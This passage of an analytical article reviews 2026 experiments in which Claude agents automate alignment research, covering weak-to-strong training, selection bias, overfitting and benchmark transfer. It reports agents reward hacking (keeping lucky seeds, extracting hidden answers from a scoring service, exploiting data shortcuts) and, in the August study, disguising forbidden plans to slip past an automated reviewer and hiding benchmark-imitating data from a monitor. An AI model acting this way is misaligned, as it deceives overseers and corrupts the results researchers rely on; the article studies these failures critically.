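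This is an advantage only when the strong model starts with reasonable estimates. Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 and got no clear improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to weak initial estimates. If both models make the same mistakes, their agreement would wrongly suggest that the supervisor is reliable, and the method can't detect this without correct answers.

Overlap Density (PGR 0.75) leaves the weak labels as they are and decides which of them to train on. It runs every training example through the strong model and records the model's internal activations, which tend to be similar for similar examples. One can picture each example as a point in space, with related examples close together. The method then scores each example on four things:

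- whether a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict this example's weak label from its position
- what share of the nearest examples have the same weak label
- how close those nearest examples are
- how confident the supervisor was, with a preference for moderate confidence (a probability of about 0.89 for its chosen answer)

It takes a weighted sum of the four scores, keeps the top half of the examples, balances them between the two answers and fine-tunes the student on what remains.

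If the supervisor labels an example A and nine of its ten nearest neighbours also have the label A, the label fits the way the strong model organises the data, and the example gets a high score. If only two of them do, the label may well be a mistake. In their notes on the method, the agents explain that they favour moderate confidence because a label given with very high confidence may reflect a shortcut, while a very uncertain one is mostly noise.

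This should work well against scattered errors, which differ from the labels on similar examples, but much less well against consistent ones. A supervisor that always preferred the longer reply would give the same wrong label to whole groups of similar examples, so those labels would look predictable. The student models in OpenAI's 2023 study had the same weakness.

Unlike the trust functions described earlier, neither method needs correct answers to run. But correct answers indirectly influenced both methods, because the agents kept or dropped ideas according to PGR, which is calculated using correct answers. The agents presumably chose settings such as the weights in Overlap Density the same way. A developer using either method on a fuzzy task would have to take those settings from a task with an answer key.

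The other three methods vary widely in complexity. One of the simplest (PGR 0.68) trains the student on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then continues on the full set at half the learning rate, so that the later, noisier examples change the student less. The most elaborate (0.93) searches the strong model's internal activations, without using labels, for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. It gives more weight to weak labels that fit the pattern, then adjusts the student until it chooses the same reply regardless of the order in which the two appear. Finally, it combines the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

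Wen and colleagues checked whether the long search had piled up tricks that each added a little to the score on one dataset. They counted lines of code and had Claude rate how complex each method was. Complexity rose with PGR early on, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. The agents regularly removed parts of their methods to see which ones mattered, which helped keep the methods short. The researchers reported that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have.

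### Starting directions and the narrowing of ideas

The main controlled comparison of ways to organise the agents tested the effect of giving them starting directions. Each agent in one team of nine got its own short, vague direction, while a second team of nine got none. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the example of combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, and Anthropic mentions others, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The team without them still reached almost three times the human baseline, or somewhat below 0.69.

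Wen and colleagues think the second team fell behind because its agents soon concentrated on a few ideas. To measure this, they had Claude sort every proposed method into one of eleven families, such as self-training (where a student learns from its own predictions), data filtering or changes to the loss function. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices at each point in the search:

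H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on the same family, H is 0. If they work on nine different ones, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.17. If six work on self-training and the other three each try something different, H is about 1.45, equivalent to an even split over fewer than three families.

Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions but stayed higher in the other team, because the agents without directions converged on self-training and a few other families of methods. The measure is coarse, since two self-training methods can have little in common, but other researchers have found similar narrowing. In a control run in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten parallel agents with identical prompts also made similar proposals.

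Communication between agents may make the problem worse. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups of language-model agents generating research ideas easily gave up variety in favour of agreement. The agents in Anthropic's experiment read each other's findings on a shared forum throughout. Since the comparison concerned only the starting directions, it can't show how much of the narrowing came from the forum.

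Narrowing can also be useful, because a team that has found something good should spend time refining it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the full paper on the August study, measured entropy the same way for ten teams working on ten different problems. Most teams settled on one kind of method partway through, and on average about a fifth of the final score came after that point. The risk is that a team settles before anyone has tried the better alternatives.

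The April comparison also does not show why the directions helped. They kept the agents working on different approaches, but they also reflected some human judgement about which approaches were worth trying. A third team given varied directions picked at random would have helped separate these two effects.

### Impressions from development

Wen and colleagues also offer several lessons from building the system. They report seeing these patterns consistently across many development runs but did not validate them at full scale, so the lessons deserve less weight than the comparison of starting directions.

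Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. The researchers first required them to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, run the full training and analyse the results, in that order. This pushed agents into full-scale training before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Agents without a prescribed sequence tended to run a small experiment first and only committed to full training if it worked. In its summary, Anthropic writes that too much structure hurt progress "badly", which is more emphatic than the underlying evidence, and doesn't mention that the finding came from development runs.

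Specific ideas also did worse than vague directions. The researchers had Claude write a large pool of detailed research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Many of the ideas were similar, self-training was again common, and some ideas that sounded well founded did not work. Agents given a vague direction could drop an idea after a bad early result, while agents assigned a detailed idea kept using computing time on it.

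The way agents shared findings also mattered. The researchers tried a keyword search over a common database, a search tool that agents could query remotely, and a full copy of everyone's findings inside each sandbox. The local copy worked best. Agents could browse it and find results they would not have thought to search for. Both kinds of search required an agent to know what to look for, and in practice it typed in a few keywords.

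Finally, the team considered evolutionary search, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring ideas and varies them. This method maintains variety well, but it selects ideas only by score. If an idea gets a negative PGR because its training run became unstable, an evolutionary program may abandon the whole approach, while an agent that reads the training logs can find the cause, lower the learning rate and try again. Wen and colleagues support this mostly by argument and give no figures comparing the two methods.

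### Whether volume can replace research taste

A common objection to automated research is that current models lack "research taste", the intuitive sense of which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for this. If experiments are cheap, agents could "brute force" their way to results that a researcher with good taste would have reached more directly. They might also succeed with approaches that such a researcher would have given up on. The April agents made progress in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues add that if taste means picking directions that turn out well, research may need diversity more than taste. For example, an elegant statistical model of label errors can perform worse than a simple method in which a model learns from its own outputs.

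This could work when ideas are quick to test, because agents can make up for poor taste by trying many of them. As a rough example, suppose one in 50 of the agents' ideas is good, compared with one in five of an experienced researcher's, and each idea takes two hours to test. In 800 hours, the agents can test 400 ideas one after another and should find about eight good ones. If each test took a month, the agents would need about four years to find one good idea, and the researcher would need five months.

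The scoring also has to be reliable. If one in 20 of the bad ideas scored well by chance, the 400 tests would produce about 20 false successes along with the eight real ones, and someone would have to tell them apart. Trying more ideas on a fuzzy task only gives people more results to judge.

The April results partly support the claim. Claude agents with no starting directions still beat the human baseline by a wide margin, on a problem where attempts were easy to test and received a numerical score. But they did much worse than the agents given directions, so making many attempts wasn't enough by itself. People supplied the variety, and when the researchers had Claude write the ideas in advance, the ideas were too similar.

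In August, however, Chen and colleagues found that agents that started from human researchers' ideas scored about the same as agents that didn't. Giving five agents different human directions made their early methods more varied but did not raise the final score. But all of these agents had read the same review of earlier research and could abandon the human ideas at any time, so the experiment did not test whether the ideas themselves were useful.

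Besides choosing directions in the April experiment, people chose the problem, the pair of models, the datasets, the score and the baselines, and they spent considerable effort removing shortcuts from the data. The agents had no part in these choices, each of which affected whether a high PGR would be meaningful. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, left them out when he wrote in his newsletter that choosing directions was the only meaningful part people played.

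Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. Designing good evaluations by trial and error is hard because there is no simple score for a good test. To study whether agents can do this work, Li and colleagues had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, create benchmarks for AI research agents over ten rounds of revision, with varying amounts of human direction. They wanted difficult but sound benchmarks, so the same model ran five automated checks on each version for problems such as leaked answers or impossible tasks.

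With no human direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy to be of much use, with Muse Spark itself scoring 90 out of 100. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on judging whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. When they gave the agent only a sentence of direction, Muse Spark scored 84.4 on the result. When they gave the agent a detailed specification and selected source material, Muse Spark's score fell to 43.5. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the process, scored 83.1 on the first version and 65.9 on the second. On another benchmark, about spotting research ideas that had already failed, detailed direction lowered Claude's score by only about six points.

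These tests are small, with ten tasks per benchmark, and the version without human direction came from a single run in which the agent also chose its own topic. Li and colleagues supplied the specification and the source material together, so it's unclear which helped more. They expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

Their result still differs from Anthropic's, because vague directions were enough for the April agents and detailed ones did harm. This may be partly because Claude wrote Anthropic's detailed ideas before any experiments had been run, whereas human researchers wrote Meta's specifications. The April agents could also correct a poor start by watching their PGR. An agent designing a benchmark can see how low the solvers score, but a low score can mean either that the questions are hard or that they are broken. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*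 (2026) reports similar trouble among agents that had no score to follow, whose recurring failures included poor judgement of what is worth publishing and difficulty backing out of dead ends.

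## How far the 2026 result holds: cheating, selection and transfer

The agents' PGR of 0.97 would matter most if it came from a generally better way to train students on weak labels. A high score could also come from cheating, luck in a long search, or quirks of one dataset and one pair of models. Wen and colleagues investigated all three, and several of their findings are evidence against a general advance.

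### Reward hacking in the April experiment

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was designed to measure. PGR is meant to measure how well a student learns from a weak supervisor, so an agent that got the right answers some other way was reward hacking.

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the student choose that answer. In the coding task, the researchers had collected programs from many language models so that no single model's style would give the answers away. An agent grouped the programs by the model that had written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct programs.

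On the coding task, agents also wrote tests, ran the programs and read off the results. This uses neither the weak supervisor's labels nor the strong student's knowledge, so the resulting PGR is not evidence about weak-to-strong training.

Other hacks relied on the scoring service. Training depends partly on a random seed, a number that settles details such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces slightly different students with different seeds. Agents trained students with many seeds and kept the one that scored best. In an extreme case, an agent used the luckiest student to train the next generation, picked the luckiest of those, and so on. Agents also used the service's responses to work out some of the correct answers it was meant to hide.

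Wen and colleagues predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so the 0.97 should be free of them. But Anthropic doesn't explain in either of its accounts how the researchers spotted the hacks or how many entries they disqualified, so it is hard to judge how many they might have missed. The data shortcuts and the code execution are less of a worry for the 0.97, because they arose on mathematics and code and the 0.97 comes from chat preference, but seed selection and misuse of the scoring service could happen on any task with a scorer.

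Limiting submissions eliminated the hacks only when the cap was roughly ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks came back. A cap was unlikely to stop the data shortcuts, since an agent that knows that the most common answer is usually right needs only one submission.

Seed selection is harder to classify than the other hacks, because the agents' job was to keep whatever scored best, and choosing between seeds by PGR is the same operation as choosing between methods. Li and colleagues count "training or selecting on held-out test data" as reward hacking, which would cover much of what the April rules allowed. The August study also counted it as cheating to resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Li and colleagues also list a subtler hack, forcing a student's predictions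 to match the known balance of answers in the test set. The April team had balanced correct and incorrect programs to remove one shortcut, but an agent that knows about the balance can use it as another.

### How a test set becomes a validation set

The April agents could score their methods on the test set as many times as they liked, so it in effect served as a validation set. A test result is a fair estimate only if no research choices depended on it, and the agents' choices depended on it throughout. The test set included unfamiliar data from other sources, but the agents were optimising their score on that data too.

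A simple calculation shows how much selection can inflate a score. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.90, and chance makes each measured score vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.03. A single score will be 0.90 on average. The highest of 100 independent scores drawn from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

expected best score ≈ 0.90 + 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.975

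The winner therefore looks about 0.075 better than it is, although it is no better than the other 99. The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 0.046 for the best of ten to 0.097 for the best of a thousand.

The standard deviation of 0.03 is an assumption, and real searches differ from the example in other ways. Methods vary in quality, so the top score often belongs to a method that is better. The agents also copied one another's code, which made their attempts less independent. Both facts reduce the inflation of the top score, while trying many seeds for each method increases it. Luck still can't explain most of the improvement over the human baseline. For the best of 100 equally good methods to reach 0.97 from a true value of 0.23, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.3, ten times the figure in the example. Because of selection, the method's true PGR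 may be nearer 0.9 than 0.97, but there is little reason to doubt that it beats 0.23.

Fresh test data removes only part of this bias. It would correct for a lucky seed whose student scored well only because it suited the original test examples. But a lucky seed may also produce a student that is better than the method usually produces, and that student would still score well on new data. Measuring how good the method is requires several new training runs as well as new data.

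### How much agents overfit in practice

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how much research agents overfit when they reuse a validation set. They gave Claude Opus agents eight machine-learning tasks, including reward modelling. The agents submitted models over up to several hundred rounds and saw only a validation score for each. On all eight tasks, performance on data hidden from the agents kept pace with the validation scores.

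The results changed when the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. For several tasks, they also made cheating more rewarding by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. In this setup, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The April agents fall somewhere between these two conditions, because they received only scores but some used the scores to work out the answers.

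Even slight overfitting can noticeably change PGR. In one set of Bertran and colleagues' runs, accuracy on validation and hidden data differed by up to 1.9 percentage points, enough to shift PGR by almost 0.1 if the weak supervisor and the ceiling were 20 points apart.

Those runs used a restricted form of feedback called a ladder. The scorer told the agent only whether its new model had beaten the best one so far. Agents did as well on hidden data with this single bit of information as with full numerical scores, and sometimes slightly better. The restriction also allows a mathematical guarantee, because the agent's choices can depend on the validation data only through a sequence of yes-or-no answers. If an agent may submit T models, the number of possible sequences leading to its j-th improvement is at most

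N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

and the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy at that point is very unlikely to exceed

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n )

where n is the number of validation examples and δ_j is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails at that improvement. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements, 5,000 examples and a total failure chance of 5%, the limit is about 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Unlimited numerical scoring comes with no comparable limit. A ladder would have made it harder for the April agents to extract answers from the scoring service, but an agent that runs the programs hardly needs feedback at all.

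Bertran and colleagues also offer a way to detect overfitting afterwards. They had a model summarise the winning strategy in a prompt of at most 128 tokens, then gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation set. If the new agent could not match the original validation result, they treated that result as suspect. This flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. Other researchers could run a similar check on the five April methods that Anthropic has described. It would catch lucky seeds, but probably not a hack like running the code, because the hack fits in a short summary and works just as well for a new agent.

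Smaller studies show that results may or may not transfer to held-out data. In one case from *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent built on the Kimi K3 model searched for a formula to fit a dataset. Within eight minutes it found one that explained 96% of the variation in the development data and 59% in hidden data outside that range. As it kept optimising the development score, it selected a formula that generalised less well than the best one it had found. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), on software for processing Quran recitations, found that agents stopped memorising the visible examples once a paragraph about a held-out test was added to their instructions. Such a warning is easy to add, but it was shown to work against memorisation, which is the crudest form of overfitting.

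### Transfer to mathematics and code

Testing a method on a different task is a stronger check than holding out part of the original dataset. Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had developed on chat preference and applied them to the mathematics and coding tasks. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate but did not allow steps to be added or removed, so no one could add a step that counted common answers or ran the programs.

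The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, and these were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. A method that uses the strong model's own judgement to correct weak labels will introduce errors when that judgement is poor.

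These results are good evidence that the best method works beyond one chat dataset. The evidence is still narrow, because all three tasks involve choosing between two answers and used the same pair of Qwen models as supervisor and student. If the researchers used the test data to choose settings for each new task, that may also have raised the scores a little. The two accounts also differ on how the team picked the methods. Wen and colleagues call them "representative", while Anthropic describes them as the two with the highest scores. If Anthropic's description is right, the agents' other methods may transfer differently.

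The test on new tasks matters because the April experiment's own test for generalisation missed some of the hacks. Each task came with an out-of-distribution test, which uses unfamiliar data. Researchers often use such tests to catch shortcuts, expecting a shortcut learned from one dataset to fail on another. But on mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the out-of-distribution tests.

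An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a mathematics problem. Five reach the correct answer and the other five each reach a different wrong answer, so the most common answer is correct. If the same thing happens on problems from a different competition, choosing the most common answer will work there too, and the shortcut will look like a general method. Running the code is another shortcut that works on both easy and hard problems.

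This weakens one reason for confidence in the chat result. The agents' chat methods did well on unfamiliar chat data, but the known hacks also did well on unfamiliar mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues chose chat preference because it resisted hacking better than the other tasks, but they had failed to foresee the hacks on those tasks and might also have overlooked one on chat. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly digest of research papers, concludes, as the researchers did, that automated research needs entirely separate datasets for evaluation.

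### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far more capable than the small Qwen student, using its production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best of the configurations the team tried improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points. This was within the noise, and even that small gain may be partly luck because the team tried more than one configuration. Wen and colleagues do not report a PGR, so readers can't tell how much of the available gap 0.5 points represents.

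Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method the company tested on Sonnet. Its summary says it was the agents' "most effective method", which readers would naturally take to mean the one that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues call it "one of" the top-performing ideas and identify it as the EM posterior method, which combines the strong model's initial estimates with the weak labels and scored 0.78 on chat preference. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* followed the summary and reported that the "winning method" had failed on Anthropic's own model. Wen and colleagues' account is probably correct, because it is more specific and its explanation of the failure fits the EM posterior method. If so, Anthropic has reported no production-scale test of the 0.97 method, and the Sonnet result neither supports nor refutes it.

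Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's initial estimates of which of two replies was better, which favoured one reply too slightly to correct the weak labels. In the earlier worked example, the strong model initially gave reply A a probability of 0.8, and the student still learned to favour A when the supervisor picked B. If the initial probability had been 0.52, the same label would have lowered it to about 0.35, and the student would have learned to favour B. When the estimates are that close to even, the method mostly reproduces the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

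The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge, and that the method itself may be sound. They only had the model answer "A" or "B" immediately, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to longer continuations. Their explanation is plausible, since models often judge better after reasoning, but it is untested. The trial also changed the model, the dataset and the training system at once, so it can't show which caused the problem.

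A search on small models may also discard approaches that would work on larger ones. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the small Qwen models because those models weren't capable enough. Repeating the search directly on a model like Sonnet 4 would avoid this problem, but each experiment would cost far more, and the April agents relied on running a great many.

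### What bootstrapping would require

Anthropic's bootstrapping proposal needs methods that still work when developers move from tasks with an answer key to fuzzy research tasks, such as scoping projects. The April experiment produced four results from applying methods to new tasks with the same small models, ranging from 0.94 to a harmful effect, and one inconclusive result from a larger model. Choosing between chat replies arguably has less in common with scoping a research project than with checking code, and four results are far too few to predict how well the methods would work for scoping.

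Wen and colleagues, like Anthropic, suggest letting agents work on several domains and datasets during the search, then testing the winning methods on new ones. The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, supports this advice. Its agents found methods that generalised when they optimised for several benchmarks, but not when they optimised for one. However, this approach uses up scorable tasks, because a new task becomes a validation set once developers use its results to choose between methods, and they then need another for the final test.

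Developers could also tell that one method had harmed the student on code only because they had the correct answers. On a fuzzy task, they could apply the same method and get a worse model without finding out. The strong model's faint preferences on the Sonnet 4 data were visible without an answer key, so a developer could check for faint preferences before training on a fuzzy task. That check would not catch a strong model whose preferences were firm but wrong.

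## Automated work on ten alignment failures, and a weaker model training a stronger one

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues turned from weak-to-strong training to failures that developers want to remove from their own models, such as deception and sycophancy. Claude agents looked for ways to train these failures out of small open models. In another experiment, a weaker Claude model chose training data for a stronger one. This is closer to Anthropic's bootstrapping proposal than anything in the April study. The work was done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and all the figures are the researchers' own.

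### The tasks and the score

The researchers studied ten failures. For each one, they picked a model of two to seven billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. Four agents first surveyed the published methods, and then five other agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the result to a separate evaluator for scoring. As in April, the agents could see one another's code and scores, but this time they submitted whole models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions.

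The rules barred the agents from training the small model on benchmark data or on text written by Claude or any larger model. Otherwise, an agent could have trained sycophancy out of the model by having it imitate a few thousand honest replies written by Claude, which would only show that Claude can write honest replies. About three-quarters of the methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs.

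Each failure came with three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the closed fraction:

closed fraction = (trained − untrained) / (1 − untrained)

Here "untrained" and "trained" are the model's scores before and after the agent's training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap, because 0.2/0.4 is 0.5. The formula looks like PGR, but it measures progress from the untrained model's score to a perfect score and involves no weak supervisor.

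The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap they closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. Suppose one method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 0.5 on each. An ordinary average slightly favors the first method, 0.53 to 0.5, but the geometric mean is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. This discourages narrow fixes. For example, the jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests in three ways, and a method that improves resistance to only two of them scores 0.

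The drawback is that scores near zero are very sensitive to noise. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average. If the untrained model got 120 of 200 right on the third benchmark, one more correct answer would close 1/80 of the gap and raise the first method's overall score from 0 to 0.2. A score of zero can therefore come from a method that does nothing or from one that works well on all but one benchmark.

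### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tests

The agents made progress on all ten failures, though much more on some than on others. The table gives the percentage of the gap that the best methods closed on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The human column includes the safety scores of ideas that failed a separate check on general ability, and a dash means nobody submitted an idea.

| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
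|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal | 96 | 0 |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 | 68 |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79 | 15 |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67 | 10 |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 | 0 |
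| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information when it should not | 57 | – |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41 | 23 |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40 | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39 | – |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26 | 12 |

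Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some held-out benchmarks differed more from the training benchmarks than others. The one for prompt injection had the model act as an agent with tools, which the training benchmarks did not. The one for power seeking was a new set of games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. The researchers chose held-out benchmarks that involved the same mechanism as the training benchmarks, so a fix for lying under pressure did not also have to work when someone instructs the model to lie.

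The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In four of the ten cases the larger model belonged to a different family, such as Phi instead of Llama, so these methods don't depend on the quirks of one family. This is broader evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, although the largest of these models had only about 14 billion parameters. For this test, the researchers chose the leading method with the best held-out score, which probably inflates the results a little.

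Petri, an open-source auditing tool, is the cleanest of the tests because it was not used in the selection. In a Petri audit, one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, trying to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge model then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

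The improvement varied a lot. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives detailed audit figures for two failures. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the best possible score of 1. On deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, even though the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have greatly overestimated how honest the model had become.

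Much of the agents' searching may also have added little. The researchers audited weak, middling and top methods for these two failures. On prompt injection, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 2.5, and the methods above it gained only another 0.4 points. On deception, the middling method scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner, though the difference was within the noise. The benchmarks may have stopped distinguishing better methods from worse ones at that point, or the small models may have been about as safe as such brief training could make them. The researchers could not tell which, because they had audited only four methods for each of the two failures.

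The variety of benchmarks mattered a great deal, because methods optimised on a single benchmark did little on others. When a team of agents optimised one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on a second, but widened the gap by 12% on a third. The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, with each team optimising a different benchmark. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but on benchmarks they had not seen, their best methods made almost no difference on average.

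Some of the jailbreak methods scored well by making the model refuse more requests in general, harmless ones included. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had a check that rejected such methods, and on two of the three benchmarks the rejected methods closed far more of the gap than the accepted ones. A model that refuses nearly everything can score as well on a jailbreak benchmark as one that refuses only harmful requests, so someone has to anticipate this shortcut and measure it separately.

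### The check on general ability

Safety training can make a model worse at ordinary work, so the researchers tested each model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the untrained model's interval.

Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so the intervals were wide, and a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before a method failed the check. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Mathematics scores were less affected, but they fell by 10 points with the reward-hacking method, which had the best safety score.

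Each of these drops could be chance on its own, which is why the methods passed. But if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. Although the tests were not fully independent, since they reused the same 200 prompts and some of the same models, it is much more likely that the methods weakened instruction-following than that all ten drops were chance.

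Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that the agents improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", but the paper claims only that the methods "largely" preserved them. The capability check could not rule out a ten-point drop in instruction-following, which would be serious for a commercial assistant. It also did not cover abilities such as coding or writing.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

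Chen's team collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. Each had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to write a proposal, under the same rules as the agents. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented them, ran the training for each with three random seeds, and scored the results on the same benchmarks.

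The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 10.9 hours). On reward hacking, the team led from its first idea because every human idea had scored zero.

The people could not test anything, though, which put them at a large disadvantage under this scoring. An agent whose method failed on one benchmark could see which one and fix the problem in the next round, while a person who made the same mistake scored zero and had no second attempt. The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence of how close those ideas were to working. The agents' figures are also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores per failure, so luck inflates them, as it did in April. Luck cannot explain a difference as large as 67% to 10% on jailbreaks, but it could account for part of the 14-point difference on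 deception.

For deception, comparing the best automated method with the best human idea gives 82% to 68%. Anthropic's chart shows a much larger difference, 85% to 20%, because it compares the average of the best automated methods from several runs with the average of all six human ideas.

Those two ideas were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave when asked neutrally, using the model's own answers as the targets. The human proposal concentrated on prompts where the model had caved in. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it was told. An experienced person came up with most of the winning approach in a working day, without running an experiment, and might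 well have thought of the agents' refinements too after seeing a few scores.

Most of the agents' proposals were conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% belonged to one family. The researchers tried to counter this by having a model reject any proposal it didn't rate as surprising enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the originals on the benchmarks. In the audits, the unusual method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

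Chen and colleagues read the comparison as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would build the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that agents find. Cost also favours this arrangement, since the model behind each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding GPUs, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

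### How often the agents cheated

After the runs, a monitoring model read through the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. The categories overlap, so the counts add up to more than 39:

- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
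- In 10 cases, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, while trying to keep the monitor from noticing.
- In 8 cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer that approved proposals before training.

Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its alignment failure. The researchers excluded all 39 from the results, so the cheating probably had little effect on the findings. The last two categories are still worrying, even if rare, because they involved attempts to mislead the overseer, not just opportunistic use of a noisy scorer.

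The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. The rate is also specific to this set-up, which blocked some of the April hacks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of research runs at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and that it was hard to predict when. It also warns that researchers who read the agents' long logs often got the wrong impression.

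### Two titles for one study

On Anthropic's blog, the study is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current version of the paper drops "Reliably" from the title and adds "Well-characterized". Other changes also narrow the claims. The blog version says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the paper refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The paper's abstract also now specifies that the human methods were "one-shot". The main results are the same in both versions.

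The new title fits the evidence better. "Reliably" is fair if it means that the agents made some progress on every failure they tried to fix, but the best sycophancy method closed only about a quarter of the gap. "Objective" was also too strong, because language models grade some of the benchmarks and all of the audits.

The qualifier "well-characterized" matters most for the wider plan. The agents could work on these failures because other people had already noticed them, defined them and built tests for them. The researchers argue that this makes the work comparatively safe to automate, since Bowkis and colleagues see the main danger in tasks that are hard to supervise. But agents would have nothing to optimise if a new model developed a failure that nobody had measured. Even a known failure may be hard to study this way if it only appears after an agent has worked for days, because a search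 that needs 150 half-hour training runs would become impractically slow. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

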